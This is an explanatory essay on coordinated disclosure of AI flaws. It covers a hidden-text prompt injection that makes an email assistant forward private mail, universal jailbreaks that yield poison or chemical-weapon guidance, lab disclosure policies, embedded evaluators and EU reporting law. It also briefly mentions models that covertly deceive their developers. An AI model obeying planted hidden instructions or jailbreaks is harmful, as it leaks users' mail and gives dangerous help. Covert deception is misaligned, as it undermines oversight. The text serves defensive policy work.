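The person who reports finding A, the hidden text that makes an email assistant forward private mail, may also want to warn the assistant's users and other companies that use the same model. But anyone who hears about the attack could leak it. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes coordinated disclosure as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

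### What a private period is for

A finder who keeps quiet is counting on the maker to fix the flaw before many attackers discover it. As an invented example, suppose a few attackers already know the hidden-text trick and use it to empty two mailboxes a day, and that attackers would empty 50 a day if everyone knew it. If the company needs 30 days to fix the problem, attackers would empty about 1,500 mailboxes after immediate publication, compared with about 60 if the finder kept the flaw secret.

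If no fix is coming, secrecy only delays the loss of 50 mailboxes a day. The delay still helps if the company is about to replace the product. But while the finding is secret, users don't know that they should turn off the assistant's ability to send mail. A public warning could bring the losses below two mailboxes a day, but only if more than 96 per cent of users acted on it. The finder could publish the warning without the hidden text, although attackers could probably reinvent a trick this simple.

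The private period can often be shorter for hosted AI than for software that customers install. CERT/CC notes that providers of online services can often get a fix to most customers quickly, while makers of some internet-connected devices have to replace the hardware. If the email company adds an approval step on its own servers, every user gets it at once.

### One flaw in many models

CERT/CC has already had to decide whom to tell about a flaw that belongs to no particular company. It published a warning that altered inputs can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, a standard method that adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. Another paper from the researchers who devised the method wouldn't repair any product. Developers who use the method could do more, but CERT/CC couldn't tell which products contained such a model. It concluded that the usual practice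 of reporting a flaw to the vendor, because the vendor is best placed to fix it, may not suit some AI flaws.

Disclosure of jailbreaks in large language models is easier to coordinate because only a few companies make the leading models, but timing is still difficult. Suppose a universal jailbreak works on four companies' models, and one company can block it in a week while another needs two months. Publishing after the first fix exposes the other three companies, while waiting for all four lets the slowest one decide when the public finds out. The finder can avoid both problems by telling all four on the same day and giving them the same deadline, but then more people know about the jailbreak before it is published.

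Open weights cause a different problem because nobody can recall a downloaded file. If an open model obeys instructions hidden in emails, companies that build assistants on it will want a better version, and it makes sense to keep the attack private until one exists. A person who wants instructions for making a poison, as in finding B, has no reason to upgrade, so a new release doesn't make it safe to publish a jailbreak of the old one. The finder can still tell the public that the model's safeguards are weak, but she may have to withhold the prompts for as long as people use the old file.

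### Transluce's 60 days

Transluce, a non-profit research lab that tests AI models, has written rules for cases like these. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, divides findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. A reproducible weakness is a security vulnerability if it passes three tests:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
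- Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Ordinary threats to confidentiality, integrity or availability generally pass. A small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards also pass, such as universal jailbreaks and failures that give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Most of what Transluce finds about models' behaviour falls into the other category, which includes flattery, manipulation, hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors.

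Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce then generally publishes the finding within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making an honest effort to fix the problem. Transluce may also warn other developers whose models could have the same weakness.

The deadline keeps a developer from delaying publication indefinitely. In 2024, OpenAI's bounty rules gave researchers less certainty, because they had to keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorised release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. When OpenAI finds bugs in other people's products, its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* sets no strict timeline and lets it publish with the vendor's permission or in certain other circumstances. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, OpenAI's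 plan for handling bugs that AI finds lets a project's maintainers decide who learns of them first.

For behavioural flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a specific fix is feasible or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem, whether the developer is likely to act in time, and whether secrecy would help the public. There is a good case for publishing immediately if people could use the information to choose a safer product and attackers would learn little from it.

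Finding C, in which one group of users gets worse answers, fits that description. No attacker benefits from hearing about it, and the affected customers can't change supplier until they know. It would still be sensible to give the company some notice so that it could check whether the requests were representative. A week or two should be enough, even if fixing the model takes a year.

Transluce's policy has five exceptions. Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that enable someone to make a chemical weapon, especially if the model has open weights. It may also withhold some attack prompts so that it can test whether a fix works on prompts the developer hasn't seen. It may redact personal information. It may give no advance notice to developers that retaliate against researchers or that offer them no reasonable disclosure policy with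 legal protection. A binding agreement with a developer may also prevent Transluce from following the policy at all.

Transluce wrote the policy to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum issued in December 2025. Under this requirement, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they discover. As Transluce describes it, the requirement lets each evaluator set the deadline, so a policy with a one-year embargo could apparently comply. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so AEF-1 is not an outside check on Transluce.

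### Does a missing fix change the category?

Under Transluce's third test, a finding's category depends on what the maker can do about it. Suppose two companies sell email assistants that obey the same hidden text, and the victims lose the same mail. One company can add an approval step within a week. The other company's assistant answers mail while its owner sleeps, so an approval step would defeat its purpose, and the company has no other fix. Under a literal reading of the three tests, the attack is a security vulnerability in the first product but not in the second.

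The test also gives a developer that has no fix a reason to promise one, because admitting that it has none may lose it the advance notice that Transluce generally gives for security vulnerabilities. And a finding's category could change without any change in the product, if somebody published a new defence that made a fix feasible.

The meaning of "fix" is unclear for universal jailbreaks, because blocking one technique is specific and feasible but blocking every technique isn't. Transluce still counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, which is sensible, but they pass the third test only if each technique counts as a separate flaw.

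Transluce has good reason to consider whether a fix exists, because it uses the categories mainly to decide whom to notify and when. But the label can cause confusion when other people reuse it. The CVE Program numbers vulnerabilities whether or not a fix exists, so a company could receive a report that CVE calls a vulnerability and Transluce calls a behavioural flaw. It would be clearer to classify a finding by what can go wrong, and let the prospects for a fix determine only the timetable.

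| | A fix is likely soon | No fix is in sight |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers could use the details** | Tell the maker first; publish with the fix or at a fixed deadline | Tell the maker and anyone who can limit the damage; then warn the public without the attack details |
| **Attackers gain little from the details** | Give the maker time to check the evidence, then publish | The same, with advice on how users can avoid the problem |

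Under this scheme, the assistant that answers mail overnight is still vulnerable. Its maker gets a short period to prepare before customers learn that a stranger can steal their correspondence by sending an email. Customers can then decide whether the convenience is worth the risk.

### Safe harbour

People who look for jailbreaks usually have to break the developer's terms of use, because testing for them means asking for forbidden content. They could lose their accounts or face legal threats. Safe harbour is a promise not to take legal or account action against researchers who test in good faith.

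*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the 2025 paper that led up to the FLARE-AI form, calls for such protection, standard reports and a shared coordination centre. Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company, published a co-author's account of the proposals. The standard report would resemble the later FLARE-AI form, but would also explain how to reproduce the problem, which the form doesn't require. Developers would define what researchers may test and exempt those who stay within these limits from liability. The co-author warns that broad terms of service that prohibit reverse engineering or automatic data collection can deter people. A test with several hundred requests, like the one behind finding C, may well collect data automatically.

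The co-author also helped found Disclose.io, which supplies standard safe-harbour wording for software companies, and credits it with helping to make disclosure policies normal. Bugcrowd would gain business if AI companies followed its recommendation to offer bounties for safety and trustworthiness flaws. But experts at a Stanford, MIT and Princeton workshop also asked for legal protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

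A company's promise covers only that company. If the email company rents its model from another firm, the reporter of finding A needs protection from both. The promise may also leave out findings whose reporters most need protection. Gleave and his co-author, Rich Barton-Cooper, point out that safe harbour may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because developers often exclude them from their security programmes. Companies could solve this by protecting people who report jailbreaks even when they don't pay them. Google's reasons for not paying for jailbreaks don't justify suspending the account of someone who reports one.

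The proposed coordination centre would send each report to all the affected parties and manage the publication date. The FLARE-AI form already does part of the distribution, as Carnegie Mellon University explains, but someone would still have to get several companies to agree on a date. CERT/CC has arranged such agreements for software since 1988, and it would need people who understand jailbreaks to do the same for AI.

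### The case against secret jailbreak reports

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave also tried Google's in-product feedback tools, which let them mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the technique behind it or find out whether anyone had read the report.

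Companies may have a legal reason for staying silent. Legal scholars have warned that if a developer documents its model's risks, the record could later help someone prove negligence. Gleave and Barton-Cooper infer that some companies would rather not acknowledge reports. They don't show that this explains any particular silence, and outsiders couldn't tell whether a company was avoiding reports or lacked the staff to answer them. But if an independent coordinator also received the report, there would be a record of it whether or not the developer replied.

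They object most strongly to the non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology programmes, which have no end date. In software disclosure, an embargo traditionally lasts a few months, and the finder can tell other affected companies privately in the meantime. The biology agreements don't clearly allow that, so a researcher who signs one and finds a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model may be unable to warn the competitor.

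Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is less restrictive. Anyone can report without signing an agreement, publish after agreeing on the timing, and tell other developers about the same jailbreak, though the programme doesn't pay for reports. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suspect that Anthropic was more open here because of outside pressure after the US government's intervention over Fable 5, since biological risks are no less severe than cyber risks.

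They ask developers for four changes:

- **Narrower secrecy.** Researchers would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could always inform governments and other affected developers.
- **Published criteria for severity.** An expert should be able to work out in advance how a jailbreak would score. Ideally, an independent expert would hear appeals, and a developer that overruled the expert would have to include the decision in published statistics.
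- **Programmes that stay open all year** and cover many kinds of harm.
- **Regular sharing** of jailbreak data and defences between companies.

One longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. It would check who submitters are, grade jailbreaks by one standard, and notify every affected developer and relevant government body at the same time under a limited embargo. Afterwards, it would help the finder publish, pay them a bounty funded by the developers, and release figures on how long each company took to fix its models.

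Developers would probably reply that a jailbreak doesn't stop working everywhere when one company blocks it. A general description can be enough for a skilled person to rebuild the technique, and it may still work on older or open models. Google has objected that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so a fixed embargo would often end before the work was finished. A clearinghouse would also collect working jailbreaks for every major model, making it an obvious target for thieves.

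The danger of reconstruction is a good reason to keep some techniques secret for a long time. It doesn't justify hiding the number of jailbreaks, their severity or the time each fix took, or failing to tell another affected developer. Gleave and Barton-Cooper dispute Google's point because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. But if a fix does take years, users have more reason to know about the problem in the meantime.

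Requiring long silence can also backfire, because some researchers refuse to sign the agreements and publish on social media instead, which gives developers no private period. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, including OpenAI, so he has a professional interest in the terms, but he also knows them better than most critics.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, some outsiders have had much better access to AI companies' systems than people who send in reports. In return, these outsiders have accepted limits on what they can publish.

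| Agreement | What the evaluators can publish | What the company can keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | The results of METR's risk assessments | Certain sensitive findings |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | Confidential information, including evidence, and some information from talks with employees |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A report under Transluce's editorial control | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

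METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has six people working at Anthropic. The company can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything: some information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Software makers use the first reason to justify an embargo. The second is unrelated to protecting users and still applies after the company fixes a flaw.

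A team from Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, will spend four months at OpenAI examining training, testing and internal use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to describe such conditions "meta-transparency" and an essential part of the pilot.

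Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI was due to start in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI will see the report before release and can request redactions, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the agreement falls under the last exception in Transluce's own disclosure policy. Outsiders can't attack an internal model directly, but they also can't tell whether it is deceiving the OpenAI staff who rely on it.

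Transluce states openly that OpenAI's programme does not give the "employee-level" access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than promised. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI set out for outside assessors in September included time to fix findings before publication. That is reasonable for a security hole. It's less clear what a developer would fix if an assessor found that the developer's tests for deception were poor, since that finding is mainly useful for telling people how far to trust the test results.

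METR's work at Anthropic shows the value and limits of giving outsiders access to private reports. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An outsider with only the public report couldn't have made that correction. Brinsa objects that readers got METR's conclusion without most of the evidence.

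A short statement about the redactions can help with this. In an earlier exercise with four companies, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers still had to trust METR, but they knew how much the missing material mattered. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for more, including full editorial control for evaluators and openness about the terms of their access.

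Readers also need to know who the evaluators are. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1 because its employment question covers only people who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of the company, and METR correctly answered "No". METR did disclose the talks, so the example shows a weakness in the checklist, not concealment by METR. Bak-Coleman adds that the standard can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. That hope could lead evaluators to accept a redaction they would otherwise contest, and outsiders couldn't tell.

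### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, sets deadlines for telling the authorities about vulnerabilities and security incidents. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the act has required makers to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or another protective measure becomes available. Makers must also report severe security incidents under the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, but the final report on an incident is due within a month of the fuller notice.

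Reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker also has to inform affected users, so it can't use an embargo with a researcher as a reason to stay silent once attacks have begun. For a flaw that nobody can fix, the 14-day period starts only when the maker can offer some other protection.

The EU's AI Act requires reporting when a system causes harm, rather than when someone exploits a vulnerability. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, must report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 will have little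 practical effect until the duties for high-risk systems apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has separately required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A universal jailbreak that nobody has misused is not yet a serious incident, so this article doesn't require developers to report it.

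If someone tries finding A only on a test mailbox, the email company doesn't have to report it under Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act. Once a stranger uses it to steal real mail, the company has 24 hours to report it, if the Act covers its product. The Act probably covers an assistant sold as an app, but coverage is less certain for one that exists only as a website. Finding B would trigger a duty under the AI Act only if the poison recipe led to serious harm and the law covered the system or its model. Finding C could be a serious incident if the unequal answers broke discrimination law and the assistant were a high-risk system. Most email assistants aren't high-risk, so the company could know about the unequal answers without having to tell the authorities under either Act.
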